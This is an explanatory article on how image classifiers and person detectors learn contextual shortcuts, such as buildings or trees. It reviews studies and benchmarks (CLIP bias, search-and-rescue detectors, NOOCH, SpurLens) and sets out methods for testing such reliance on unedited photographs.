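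When either of two features would predict the label, a network tends to learn the easier one. Mucsányi and colleagues cite experiments in which networks learned colour over size, size over shape, and shape over orientation, regardless of network design or training method. The proposed explanation is that a network needs fewer parameters to sort images by colour than by shape.

Text classifiers behave similarly. When researchers trained a small language model to separate Spanish code from English prose, it then sorted English code and Spanish prose by language rather than by whether the text was code. The researchers tested pairs of 37 text features this way and rated each feature's *strength*, much as chess players are rated. The difference in strength predicted which feature the model would use in 92% of the pairs left out of the rating calculation. However, the ratings depended on the training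 method. Ratings from retraining the whole model correlated only weakly with ratings from training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. There may therefore be no single ranking of buildings, trees and people that holds for every way of training a detector.

A few exceptions in the training set may not be enough to prevent a shortcut. If 95% of 1,000 images follow the building rule, only 50 contradict it. A large network can apply the rule to the other 950 and memorise the 50, which gives it perfect training accuracy without a general ability to recognise people. Lim and colleagues note that networks in earlier studies fit the exceptions almost perfectly in training but still failed on new images of the same kind.

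The exceptions also need to include difficult cases. Suppose every "person only" photograph is a close-up. A model could then follow the rule "report a clear figure anywhere, but a faint one only near a building" and never make a mistake in training. It would recognise close-ups in a forest but miss a hiker on a distant path. To rule this out, the training set would need distant people away from buildings, as well as posts and bushes that look a bit like people.

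### Links that come from captions

A model can learn such links without any "person" labels. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, learned from images paired with text. It turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists for a matching image and caption closer together and the lists for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of an albatross" and picks the closest.

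Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, split the score for each phrase into parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{object}+\text{context}+\text{interaction}+\text{remainder}$$

The interaction part comes from the combination of object and scene. Peng and colleagues argue from the mathematics of the training objective that frequent pairings strengthen this part and also bring the scene's numbers closer to the object's name. The effect depends on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of co-occurrence used earlier for people and buildings. If photographs with "albatross" in the caption mostly show the sea, a picture of empty sea will also get some albatross score. The model picks the wrong name when the scene favours that name by more than the object favours the right one.

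Four sizes of CLIP averaged between 65% and 78% accuracy on the land birds and water birds, but only 35% to 53% on the worst combination of bird and background. The largest model had one of the lower scores on its worst combination, 41%, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. In a similar test with cars, accuracy was 82% for familiar combinations and 37% when the background was unusual. All the images in these tests are objects pasted onto backgrounds, including the familiar combinations, so the pasting alone can't explain the difference.

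On ordinary COCO photographs, CLIP correctly identified the gender of 91.8% of men and 85.6% of women. Peng and colleagues report that this gap varied between surrounding objects according to how often each object appeared with men or women. They found similar patterns of co-occurrence in COCO and in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images. These tests did not measure person detection, but a person detector built on CLIP may start out with associations from web captions, even if its own training photographs are perfectly balanced.

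### When the person is the shortcut

In many of the cases researchers have studied, models use the person as a cue for a smaller target. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a frisbee, which a model may infer from a person because people usually take up more of the image.

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) looked for such pairs in COCO-Stuff. They trained a classifier and divided its average confidence in an object when a possible companion was present by its average confidence when the companion was absent. A high ratio means the classifier was much less sure about the object without the companion. The ratio for skis and people measures only how a person's presence affects the recognition of skis, not how skis affect the recognition of people.

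For the 20 objects whose recognition depended most on a companion, Singh and colleagues reported a mean average precision of 66.2 with the companion present and 24.5 without it. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 65.0 and 23.9. The gap probably overstates the dependence, because average precision tends to drop when the target is rarer, and these objects appear much less often without their companions. For skis, both scores use the same 39,511 images without skis, but only nine test images show skis without a person. Singh and colleagues also noticed that photographs without people show skateboards from more varied angles, which could make the boards harder to recognise.

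The counts alone would make even an optimal predictor miss some skis in photographs without people. In the COCO-Stuff images that Singh and colleagues counted, about 1.3% of the photographs with skis had no person, compared with roughly 47% of those without skis (if 54% of all the images contain a person). The absence of a person therefore divides the odds of skis by about 36, while the presence of one doesn't quite double them. If a predictor were 90% sure of skis from their appearance alone, its confidence would rise to 94% with a person in the picture and fall to 20% without one. The same asymmetry could explain why the recall gap for tennis rackets was so much larger than the hallucination gap.

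How useful a building is as a cue for a person depends largely on the person's size in the image. Somebody who fills half the picture is at least as easy to detect as the building behind them, so the building adds almost nothing. But the smallest person that counts in Visual Wake Words covers 0.5% of the image, so a building that covers 40% is 80 times as large. If a small model shrinks a 640-by-480 image to 96 by 96 pixels, that person is about 4 pixels wide and 11 tall, while the building is probably still easy to recognise. Area isn't the only thing that matters, since people have a distinctive shape and buildings vary a lot, but the building is a much more useful cue here than when the person is large.

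Trees are probably easy to recognise too. Mucsányi and colleagues note that background textures tend to be simple to recognise because a model only has to look at small parts of the image, and foliage seems a good example. But trees may predict people poorly, or may be associated with people in parks and with their absence in wilderness. A model would then gain less from trees than from buildings, unless trees happened to be strongly correlated with one label in the dataset.

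We should therefore expect the surroundings to matter most for people who are distant, partly hidden or badly lit, and for objects that resemble people. With the odds from the invented dataset, a model would mistake a postbox on an empty street for a person even if it looked only 25% like one, and would miss a hiker on a bare hillside who looked 75% like one.

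## What do person detectors rely on in practice?

A detector that draws a box around a postbox and labels it "person" may be relying on the street around the postbox or on a resemblance between the postbox and a person. Testing it on the same postbox in an empty field would help to tell which. Its confidence score would fall if it relied on the street, but it would repeat the error if it relied on the resemblance. A new camera could also cause errors, wherever the postbox stood, by making everything look darker, blurrier or smaller than in the training images.

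Few tests of person detectors separate these explanations. Most count errors on new photographs in which the surroundings, people and cameras all differ from those in the training set. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that changes an object's surroundings but keeps the object, criticises two earlier benchmarks for varying several things at once.

### False alarms in a forest without people

The most detailed recent counts come from search and rescue. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests four detectors that drones might use to look for missing people under trees. With an *open-vocabulary* detector, an operator types what to look for, such as "person" or "bag", and the detector draws a box around whatever seems to match. The researchers left clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags on forest floors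 and filmed them with a handheld camera from about the height of a low-flying drone. Of the 4,400 test images without a person, 4,220 show belongings and 180 do not.

Every box drawn on these images for the query "person" is a false alarm. The table counts boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25. A box is "on a belonging" if the area it shares with the item's box is at least half of the area the two cover together, and "on background" if it touches no labelled item. Boxes that overlap an item by less than half count only towards the total. Fine-tuning means further training on forest images with people and belongings, and the fine-tuned rows are averages of three training runs.

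| Detector | Training | False alarms | On a belonging | On background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | as supplied | 3,977 | 2,936 | 818 |
| GroundingDINO | fine-tuned | 5,172 | 4,064 | 822 |
| OmDet-Turbo | as supplied | 3,686 | 2,330 | 949 |
| OmDet-Turbo | fine-tuned | 3,790 | 2,736 | 686 |
| GLIP | as supplied | 89,942 | 5,236 | 64,146 |
| GLIP | fine-tuned | 27,913 | 5,137 | 13,473 |
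| OWLv2 | as supplied | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OWLv2 | fine-tuned | 216 | 162 | 41 |

For every detector except GLIP, most false alarms were on belongings. The images show about 5,700 items, so GroundingDINO reported roughly five false people for every ten items before fine-tuning and seven after. A glove or a bag covers little of a forest scene, so the forest alone can't explain why the false detections fell on these items.

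It's debatable whether mistaking unworn clothing for a person counts as relying on context. In most training photographs, a jacket is inside the box labelled "person" because somebody is wearing it, so training rewards a detector for treating jackets as part of a person. A coat on the ground may also look like somebody lying down. Both explanations are closer to confusion with person-like objects than to reliance on surroundings. Separate counts for each kind of item would help tell these explanations apart, since a glove looks much less like a whole person than a coat does, but the published counts combine them.

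The wording of the query mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked for "person" together with the five kinds of belongings, the number of false "person" boxes fell from 5,172 to 301 for the fine-tuned GroundingDINO, from 27,913 to 3,172 for GLIP and from 3,790 to 1,375 for OmDet-Turbo. OWLv2, which scores each word separately, gave the same results as before. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that a detector may assign a bag to "person" when the query offers no better label. They add that this can't be the whole explanation for GLIP, whose total fell by about 25,000 while its alarms on belongings fell by only about 4,000. GroundingDINO's alarms on bare background also dropped, from 822 to 71. The trees were the same under both queries, so the forest by itself can't account for the difference. (Fine-tuning used the six-word query, which may be why GroundingDINO got worse when asked only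 for a person.)

GLIP's results are harder to interpret. As supplied, it produced about 20 false alarms per image, 71% of them on bare background. Some were probably on stumps or trunks that resemble people, but GLIP may also have learned that people appear in woods, or it may give high scores to everything. Every image shows a forest, so there are no treeless images from which to calculate a hallucination gap for trees. The researchers also show examples from the 180 images with neither people nor belongings. In these, detectors confidently boxed small objects on the forest floor, and again seem to have mistaken the objects themselves for people.

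The detectors also use the confidence scale differently. OWLv2 as supplied raised no false alarms partly because its scores are low in general. At a threshold of 0.5, it also found none of the people in the test set. Average precision on people, which depends on how a detector ranks its boxes and not on a fixed threshold, was similar for all four detectors as supplied. With the six-word query, it ranged from 54.3 to 58.0, while the number of false alarms ranged from 0 to 91,457.

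### Surfboards, stop signs and skis

A detector can also use context when it gets the answer right, and counting errors won't reveal that. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of SSD, an older detector trained on COCO, to find out whether its "person" detections used features of other objects.

They began by finding a "concept vector" for each object. For surfboards, this is a list of weights, one for each filter in a chosen layer of the network, such that the weighted combination responds where there is a surfboard. They then took a single "person" detection and traced its score backwards through the network with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

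$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and $z_j$ is the total that *j* received. If one input contributed 6 and another 3, the first gets two-thirds of the relevance. At the chosen layer, the researchers kept only the part of the relevance that lay along the concept vector *v*, and traced that part back to the pixels:

$$R_{\text{concept}}=R\cdot v$$

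The published examples show one person with a surfboard, one with a stop sign and one with skis. In each, the remaining relevance was concentrated on the object. Motzkus and colleagues conclude that the detector uses these features even though it doesn't need them to recognise a person. This is quite plausible for skis, because COCO rarely shows them without a person.

Three pictures can't show how common this is, and the method doesn't show how large the effect is. It filters out whatever doesn't match the surfboard vector, so the map could highlight the surfboard whether the board supplied half of the evidence for a person or a hundredth of it. Comparing the relevance before and after filtering would give some idea of the share. The researchers made that comparison for wheels but report no such figures for the "person" examples.

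The vector may also represent something other than what its name suggests. When Motzkus and colleagues sorted images by how much the detector used its "wheel" vector, neighbouring images showed wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. They concluded that such vectors tend to capture particular views of an object rather than the general concept. A "skis" vector could even represent a skier's legs, because almost every photograph of skis also shows them. The researchers learned these vectors from outlines of the object, which should reduce the risk, but they warn that outlines don't guarantee the right meaning.

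The main limitation of attribution is that it describes how a score came about but doesn't show what the score would have been without the surfboard. Testing that requires removing the board from the image. The researchers ran a removal test for eyes and wheels, and found that deleting the pixels their maps ranked highest lowered the detector's score faster than deleting random ones. They don't report that test for surfboards, stop signs or skis. Even if the board does contribute to the score, removing it might make little difference when the surfer is in plain view.

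The examples therefore make it likely that nearby objects can affect a COCO detector's "person" output. They don't show that the detector would miss a surfer without a board or falsely detect one on an empty beach, and the researchers didn't test buildings or trees as cues for people.

### Poles, leaves and traffic lights

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, hand-sorted the mistakes of Checkerboards, then one of the best detectors on the Caltech benchmark, which consists of video from a car driving around Los Angeles. They set it to give one false alarm per ten images, which produced 402 false alarms and 148 missed pedestrians. Some false alarms were badly placed or duplicate boxes on real people, and some came from annotation mistakes, but the largest group was on background, mainly vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights.

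Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that the detector needed a wider view of the street, not that it associated streets with people. Checkerboards classified each small window of the image by its colours and edges, using hand-designed features. In such a window, a piece of lamp post as tall as a person can look much like a person, but a taller view would show the post continuing upwards. The researchers recommended giving detectors this taller view and a rough estimate of height. Human annotators looking at the same single frames made about a tenth as many errors, so the images contained enough information to do much better.

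They also compared how much detectors improved with an added component that used nearby pedestrians as context. It cut the miss rate (the share of pedestrians not found, averaged over several false-alarm levels) by about 5 percentage points for detectors that started at 48% and 35%. It made almost no difference for Checkerboards, which started at 19%. This fits the earlier calculation that context matters less when the evidence from the person's figure is clearer, although the component was designed for weaker detectors and may also have suited Checkerboards poorly.

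Most of the misses involved small or partly hidden people. Small figures were often blurry and poorly exposed, so the researchers checked whether blur or low contrast caused the misses. Neither was related to the detector's scores, so they attributed the difficulty to the small number of pixels. They also suspected that the detector missed cyclists and people seen from the side because the training set contained few of them. That would be a bias in the pictures of people themselves, and balancing the backgrounds wouldn't fix it.

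Neural networks have since replaced hand-designed features. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a neural network, VGG, removed many of the background errors, though background was still the main source of error. Modern networks usually use much more of the image around each box. This helps them reject lamp posts, but it also gives them more opportunity to learn from the surroundings, so the mix of errors found in 2016 may not apply to them.

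*A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes false positives as a problem that still has no effective solution. One of its remedies splits each candidate box into parts and rejects the box if the parts don't look enough like a person. This targets objects that resemble people, and would do little about a real person the detector misses because they are standing in an unusual place.

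### From streets to orchards

If detectors learn to associate people with buildings, they should do worse among trees. The published experiments on two off-road datasets don't test this, although the datasets seem ideal for it.

For the larger benchmark, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, filmed 11 people in a Florida orange grove and a Pennsylvania apple orchard, from a tractor and a pickup truck. It has 76,662 images with people and 19,262 without. They trained three detection methods on these images, each either successful or widely used in city driving. The results therefore show how well methods developed for streets work when trained on orchard images, but not whether a detector trained on street images depends on buildings.

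The researchers scored detectors by the share of people found, averaged over several false-alarm levels and standards of box accuracy. The three existing methods scored 44.2%, 54.6% and 9.0%, and the researchers' own detector scored 59.4%. Within the same orchards, the best of the existing methods scored 59.5% on people in typical poses but only 19.1% on people who were falling, lying down or standing on ladders. City datasets mostly show people standing or walking, so a detector actually trained on street images could fail in an orchard because of pose alone.

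Pezzementi and colleagues' own detector used more context than the others. Its input was a window of 300 by 300 pixels even when it was searching for a person 20 pixels tall, so the person could fill as little as 1% of the window. It scored 47.6% on small figures, compared with 30.3% for the best existing method. The researchers argue that without the surroundings, a random pattern in the foliage can look just like a distant person in dark clothes. The detectors differ in other ways, so the larger window may not explain all of the improvement.

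A more useful comparison for the present question is between the two orchards, using the same detector with different training images.

| Training images | Score in the orange grove | Score in the apple orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Orange grove only | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Apple orchard only | 41.9% | 61.1% |
| Both orchards | 59.1% | 65.8% |
| Both orchards and Caltech streets | 56.5% | 62.9% |

Detectors trained in the other orchard scored 10 points lower in the orange grove and 18 points lower in the apple orchard than detectors trained on site, although both are full of fruit trees. The researchers filmed both with and without people, so the presence of trees was a poor guide to whether someone was there. In the orange grove, thicker foliage and taller weeds hide more of each person, the camera was on a different vehicle, and unusual poses were rarer. Differences like these can evidently cause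 a large drop even when the background does not change from buildings to trees.

Adding city images from Caltech to the orchard images slightly lowered the scores. The researchers point to the sizes of the people. The Caltech images contain many more small figures, and small figures were the only category that improved, from 47.6% to 48.5%. The lower scores might otherwise suggest that the detector had started to expect a street. Adding orchard images to the Caltech images improved detection on Caltech, perhaps because the orchard images show more varied poses and more people behind obstacles.

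The smaller dataset has 1,018 images of meadows, woods, construction sites, farmland and paddocks. In *OPEDD*, Neigel, Ameli and colleagues tested Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each person. Its average precision was 0.39 out of 1 after training on COCO alone, and 0.45 after further training on their own images. They ran no comparison on city photographs, and COCO is a general collection rather than a set of street scenes. Their images also include people doing handstands, hiding, and covering their heads with clothes, so the further training could have helped with any of these as well as with the unfamiliar backgrounds.

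### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained simple models on each of six datasets and tested each model on all six. When the test images came from a different dataset, average precision fell from 71.1 to 45.6 for drawing boxes around people, and from 43.7 to 23.4 for deciding whether a photograph contained a person.

Two of the datasets, Caltech-101 (unrelated to the Los Angeles videos) and MSRC, distort these averages because models trained on them scored very high on their own dataset and poorly on almost all the others. For the other four, the average of the published scores falls from 63.0 to 48.0 for detection (about a quarter) and from 21.0 to 10.6 for presence classification (about half) when models are tested on other datasets. A presence classifier uses the whole photograph, while the detector in this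 study judged only the contents of each box, so we would expect classification to fall more if surroundings were part of the problem. However, the two tasks used different methods and different amounts of training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In another experiment, which isolates one cause much better, Torralba and Efros kept each detector and its test images of people the same but drew the "no person" examples from all six datasets instead of one. Overall, average precision fell from 71.1 to 64.6. It fell from 67.4 to 52.2 for the detector trained on SUN09, a collection of scenes, but didn't fall for the one trained on ImageNet, whose "no person" examples were more varied. The people and their surroundings hadn't changed, so the lower scores must come from new background patches that the detectors mistook for people. The researchers argue that a narrow set of negative examples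 can also encourage reliance on context, since a boat classifier trained without images of empty lakes can learn to rely on the water, but they left testing this for later work.

Datasets also differ in how they depict the same kind of object. "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" reports that a program trained to identify which of 12 datasets a photograph came from was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. A similar program that saw only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars. So a detector that ignored everything outside the bounding box would still encounter unfamiliar-looking objects in a new dataset.

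Later tests with street images show the same for people. *CityPersons* (2017) introduces a pedestrian dataset from cities in and near Germany. A detector trained on the Los Angeles videos had a miss rate of 10.3% on Los Angeles test images and 46.9% on CityPersons, even though both datasets show city streets from a car. On KITTI, another driving dataset, its miss rate was only 10.5%, compared with 8.4% for a detector trained on KITTI. A detector trained on one street dataset can therefore do much worse on another, or about as well. *CityPersons* doesn't break down these results by what surrounded each pedestrian, so context could account for much of the rise from 10.3% to 46.9% or none of it.

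Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, attribute poor transfer between datasets to both the detectors and the data. Developers tune some settings of specialised pedestrian detectors, such as the preset box shapes the detectors start from, to a particular benchmark, and a general object detector performed better on new datasets. The driving datasets also have similar backgrounds and viewpoints throughout. By their count, the roughly 43,000 Caltech images contain only 1,273 different people. They note that detectors transfer poorly even between CityPersons and another European dataset, EuroCity Persons, which are very similar in camera position, resolution and region. A change in surroundings seems unlikely to explain that result.

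A detector trained on varied images can perform nearly as well on a new dataset as one trained on that dataset. Hasan and colleagues trained a general detector on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes from the web, and Wider Pedestrian, which combines driving and surveillance images. Without training on any CityPersons images, it missed 12.8% of the clearly visible pedestrians in that dataset, compared with 11.2% for the same type of detector trained on CityPersons. Varied scenes should weaken any link between people and particular surroundings. But CrowdHuman alone has almost 18 times as many labelled people as the CityPersons training set, in more poses and more often partly hidden, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of varied scenes.

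The choice of network also mattered. With the same web and surveillance images, the miss rate on CityPersons ranged from 12.8% to 16.0% depending on the network inside the detector. Hasan and colleagues also found that a transformer, Swin, performed very well in general but worse than older convolutional networks when the new images were very different from the training images. In the experiment with cats and dogs, however, the surroundings affected the transformer less than ResNet-50. A network may handle one kind of change well and another badly, so a low miss rate on a new dataset isn't good evidence that a detector doesn't rely on context.

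## How can unedited photographs reveal a shortcut?

Large collections of labelled photographs usually contain people with buildings, people without buildings, and buildings without people. A researcher can sort the photographs into these groups and compare a model's accuracy on each to test whether it uses buildings as a shortcut for detecting people. Because the photographs are unedited, every mistake is one the model could make on an ordinary photograph. They also come from a single collection, so the cameras and labelling rules differ less than they would between datasets.

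### Sorting, checking and counting

For a presence classifier and buildings, the test has five steps.

1. Take photographs that the model did not see in training and that have labels for both people and buildings, such as those in COCO-Stuff.
2. Sort them into the four groups and draw the same number at random from each.
3. Look at every selected photograph and correct its labels, without knowing how the model classified it.
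4. Run the model with the threshold it will have in use, and record its accuracy in each group.
5. Subtract to get the recall gap and the hallucination gap, and work out a margin of error for both.

For a detector, step 4 measures the share of people it boxes correctly and the share of images without people in which it draws a "person" box. Here are invented results for a classifier, with 100 images per group.

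| Image group | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both | 95 |
| Person only | 80 |
| Building only | 92 |
| Neither | 98 |

The recall gap is 15 points. The usual 95% margin for a difference between two percentages is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{100}+\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{100}}\approx 0.09$$

or about 9 points, so the true gap probably lies between 6 and 24. The hallucination gap is 6 points with a margin of about 6, so there may be no real difference there. Four times as many images would halve both margins. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, and 100 video frames of the same pedestrian would tell us little more than one.

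Checking the labels matters most for photographs that supposedly show nobody. Suppose ten of the "building only" photographs contain a distant pedestrian whom the annotators missed, and the model spots eight of them. Those eight correct answers count as false alarms, raising the apparent false-alarm rate from 8% to about 15%. *SpurLens* leaves keyboards, dining tables and sports balls out of its hallucination results because they often appear unlabeled in COCO. Photographs whose only people are below a dataset's minimum size probably need their own group, since it's unclear which answer should count as correct.

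People who check the photographs' labels shouldn't see the model's answers. If they rechecked only its mistakes, they would remove the label errors that lowered its score and keep the ones that raised it. For *ASPIRE* (2023), a method that adds training images to weaken spurious correlations, three annotators each collected 250 test photographs, some with an object's usual surroundings and some without. Each then checked the photographs the other two had collected.

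### Repeating the test for trees

The same steps work for trees, but trees and buildings often appear together. In the invented dataset used earlier, 340 of the 500 photographs with a person also have a tree, and 320 of those 340 also have a building. Of the 160 without a tree, only 80 have a building. A model that finds 95% of people near buildings and 80% of the others would find 94% of the people in photographs with a tree and 87.5% of the rest. Its recall would be nearly 7 points higher in photographs with a tree, even if it didn't use trees at all.

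We can solve this by sorting by both cues at once, which gives eight groups. We then compare photographs with and without a tree among those that show a building, and again among those that don't. In this example, both gaps would be zero. The two comparisons can also give different results, as they might in the earlier example of city parks and wilderness. At 100 images per group, the test needs 800 photographs.

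### What sorting doesn't control

The photographs with a building also differ from the others in ways besides the building. Suppose a model finds 98% of large people and 70% of small ones, whether or not a building is present. A difference in people's sizes between the two groups of photographs could then produce the whole recall gap in the first example.

| Photographs of people | Large | Small | Found |
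|---|---|---|---|
| With a building | 89 | 11 | 95% |
| Without a building | 36 | 64 | 80% |

Matching removes this difference. If we keep 36 large and 11 small people from each group, the expected gap falls to zero. But matching also discards more than half of the photographs, which widens the margin to about 11 points. A less wasteful option is to keep all the photographs and calculate the gap separately for large and small people.

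In real photographs, people near buildings may well appear smaller than other people, which would hide some of a model's dependence on buildings. Lighting could also matter if many of the photographs without buildings show dim interiors.

Crowding affects classifiers and detectors differently. A classifier needs to detect only one person to label a photograph "yes". If it has an 80% chance of detecting each person, independently of the others, it correctly labels 99% of photographs with three people. Busy streets would therefore raise its accuracy on the "both" group even if it made no use of buildings. A detector has to find everyone, and people in a crowd hide one another, so crowding would probably lower its score on the same photographs. Comparing photographs with the same number of people helps in either case.

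The person-free photographs need matching as well. Streets contain statues, posters and shop windows, and a model that reports a person there may be reacting to something shaped like one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a collection of 124 spurious correlations that mislead vision-language models, gives the example of a mannequin mistaken for a real person. A "building only" group full of shopfronts would therefore produce a hallucination gap even if the model did not use buildings as a cue for people.

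We can match only on what we can measure, so some difference in pose or clothing will always remain. Running several models on the same photographs helps a little. If one model has a recall gap of 15 points and another a gap of 3, the photographs alone can't explain the larger gap, though the model with that gap may be worse at finding small people.

### NOOCH and the area of the cue

Madras and Zemel turned COCO-Stuff into a benchmark called NOOCH, for Naturally-Occurring Out-of-Context Challenge sets. They merged the published training and validation images and divided them again into 86,302 photographs for training, 12,328 for tuning and 24,657 for testing. Each task is to determine whether a photograph contains one labelled class, such as a car.

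Their cue score is the average area of a class minus the average area of the target *Y*, both taken over the training images that contain the target. A class is a cue if its score exceeds 0.05, or 5% of the image. Suppose buildings appear in 80% of photographs with people and fill a fifth of the picture when they appear, while people fill 9% on average. The score is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.07, so buildings are a cue. If people filled 20% on average, the score would be −0.04 and buildings wouldn't be a cue, although they would appear with people just as often.

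The average covers only images that contain the target, so the score doesn't depend on how common the cue is in other images. Buildings would still score 0.07 if they also appeared in 80% of the photographs without people, even though seeing one then wouldn't help a model predict whether a person is present. Sky or walls could therefore look like cues for many objects because they appear in so many pictures. Comparing probabilities such as P(person | building) and P(person | no building) for each candidate would catch these cases.

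At the 5% threshold, around 70 of the 171 classes have at least one cue, and some have several. The cues for traffic lights are buildings, roads, sky and trees. A second threshold, β, sets how much of the image a cue must cover to count when Madras and Zemel sort photographs into hard positives and hard negatives. They probably set β to 0.1, the value given in one figure and the appendix. The main text gives 1, but that would leave no hard negatives, because no cue can cover more than the whole image, and they count thousands.

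With β at 0.1, a road that fills 8% of the picture counts as no road, which may be why so many hard positives aren't especially unusual. Of the 2,585 test photographs with a car, 1,539 (60%) are hard positives. For kites, the share is only 12% (55 of 451).

The benchmark also has a broader criterion based on "gist", the overall content of a scene. COCO has five captions for each photograph, and a language model called SBERT turns each caption into a list of numbers. The average of the five lists, *g*, represents the scene. Madras and Zemel then average *g* over all the training photographs that contain, say, a cow, and measure how closely a test photograph resembles this typical cow scene:

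$$\text{similarity}=\frac{g\cdot\bar g_Y}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\bar g_Y\rVert}$$

A photograph of a cow is a hard positive if its similarity is below a cut-off, and a photograph without a cow is a hard negative if its similarity is above a cut-off. The cut-offs were chosen so that each task had as many hard images by gist as by cue.

The cue and gist criteria often disagree. Cows standing on pavement are a hard positive by cue, because there's no grass, but not by gist, because the cows are still the subject of the picture. A photograph of a giraffe with white cows in a grassy field behind it is a hard positive by gist but not by cue. This second example also shows a weakness of the gist criterion. Captions often leave out small or incidental objects, so a low similarity may mean that the cow is tiny rather than that the setting is strange.

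NOOCH uses 12 of the 171 classes. Madras and Zemel looked for classes whose hard images had the highest average loss compared with all images. They required at least 50 hard positives and 50 hard negatives per class, and dropped four candidates that resembled other tasks. The scores therefore come from classes with a known problem, and a typical class would presumably do better.

The table gives the average AUC for ranking hard positives above hard negatives when the same network, ResNet-50, is trained in several ways. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on whichever image group has the highest loss. Waterbirds is the set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

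| Hard test images | Standard training | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOOCH, by cue | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
| NOOCH, by gist | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |

The gain on the pasted birds is five times the gain on photographs chosen by cue and ten times the gain on those chosen by gist. Madras and Zemel suggest that tests on pasted images may overestimate what such methods achieve. In Waterbirds, the training method receives exactly the groups used in the test. In NOOCH, the groups it receives cover only a target's strongest cue, while the hard images are chosen by all the target's cues or by the whole scene.

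With standard training, the network missed 83% of the neckties in hard positives (by cue) but falsely reported a tie in only 1.4% of hard negatives. Group DRO cut the misses to 38% but raised the false alarms to 24.5%, and AUC rose only from 0.742 to 0.806. Much of the apparent improvement must have come from predicting "tie" more readily. Only about 3% of the test photographs contain a tie, so ordinary training favours "no". Lowering a model's threshold can shrink a recall gap in the same way, so it's better to compare two models at thresholds that give both the same false-alarm rate, or to report AUC as well.

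### Applying NOOCH to people

"Person" is one of the 171 classes but not one of the 12 tasks. To add it, a researcher would calculate every other class's cue score and keep the classes that score above 0.05. Buildings and trees might not score that high, because people fill much of the frame in many COCO photographs. Repeating the calculation on photographs with only small people, for whom context should matter most, would lower the average area of the target.

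If buildings and trees passed, the hard positives would be photographs of people in which every listed cue covers less than a tenth of the image, and the hard negatives would be photographs without people in which at least one cue covers a tenth or more. The hard positives would then be a purer test of missing context than the "person only" group for buildings, but a gap would no longer show which cue was responsible, so the four-group test would still be needed to identify it.

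The gist criterion would need a change because captions of photographs with people contain many words like "man" and "woman", so the description of a typical person scene would partly describe the person. Hard positives would then tend to be photographs whose captions don't mention somebody in the background. Deleting such words before giving the captions to SBERT would help, although phrases like "riding a bicycle" would still imply a rider.

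### Letting software find the cues

NOOCH depends on labels for every region of the image, which few collections have. *SpurLens* replaces these labels with two models. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and the detector OWLv2 scores how clearly each photograph shows each thing. For COCO, the researchers compared the 100 highest-scoring photographs with the 100 lowest, and asked a model about the object in three wordings. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 93% of the time.

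Among five models that answer questions about images, the average recall gap across COCO's classes ranged from 10.5 points for Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, to 20.4 for the older GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3.5 reported absent objects in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without it.

These averages are somewhat too high because they use the cue with the largest gap for each object. If a model was right 90% of the time and none of 32 unrelated cues affected it, the largest of the 32 gaps would still average about 9 points by chance. The researchers compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the signal was real, but choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would give a fairer estimate of its size.

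Trees were the strongest cue for imaginary cars in three of the five models, with a hallucination gap of 17.3 points in each. Buildings were the strongest cue for imaginary boats in Qwen3.5, with a gap of 17 points. The car-free photographs all showed some other vehicle, so those with few trees probably include many aeroplanes, and a tree may indicate a roadside. Some roadsides may also have contained parked cars that COCO's annotators missed.

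There are no hallucination results for people, presumably because the researchers took target-free photographs from the same family of classes as the target, and "person" is the only class in its family. Photographs from other families would work just as well for a test of buildings and people.

### Photographs of the cue alone

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched for cues that can trigger a wrong answer by themselves. They split a network's score for each ImageNet class into components, each reflecting one way the training photographs of that class vary. One of the components for "koala" responded to eucalyptus and other plants. A researcher inspected ten components per class, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second person reviewed the findings. The team found 322 spurious features in 230 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

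The Spurious ImageNet test set covers 100 of these features, with 75 real photographs of each. Two people confirmed that every photograph showed the feature and not the object. The set includes trees and other plants without a koala, houses along a river without a gondola, and storefronts that aren't bookshops. In ten published examples of plants without a koala, one network with 1,000 possible classes gave "koala" a probability of between 36% and 74%.

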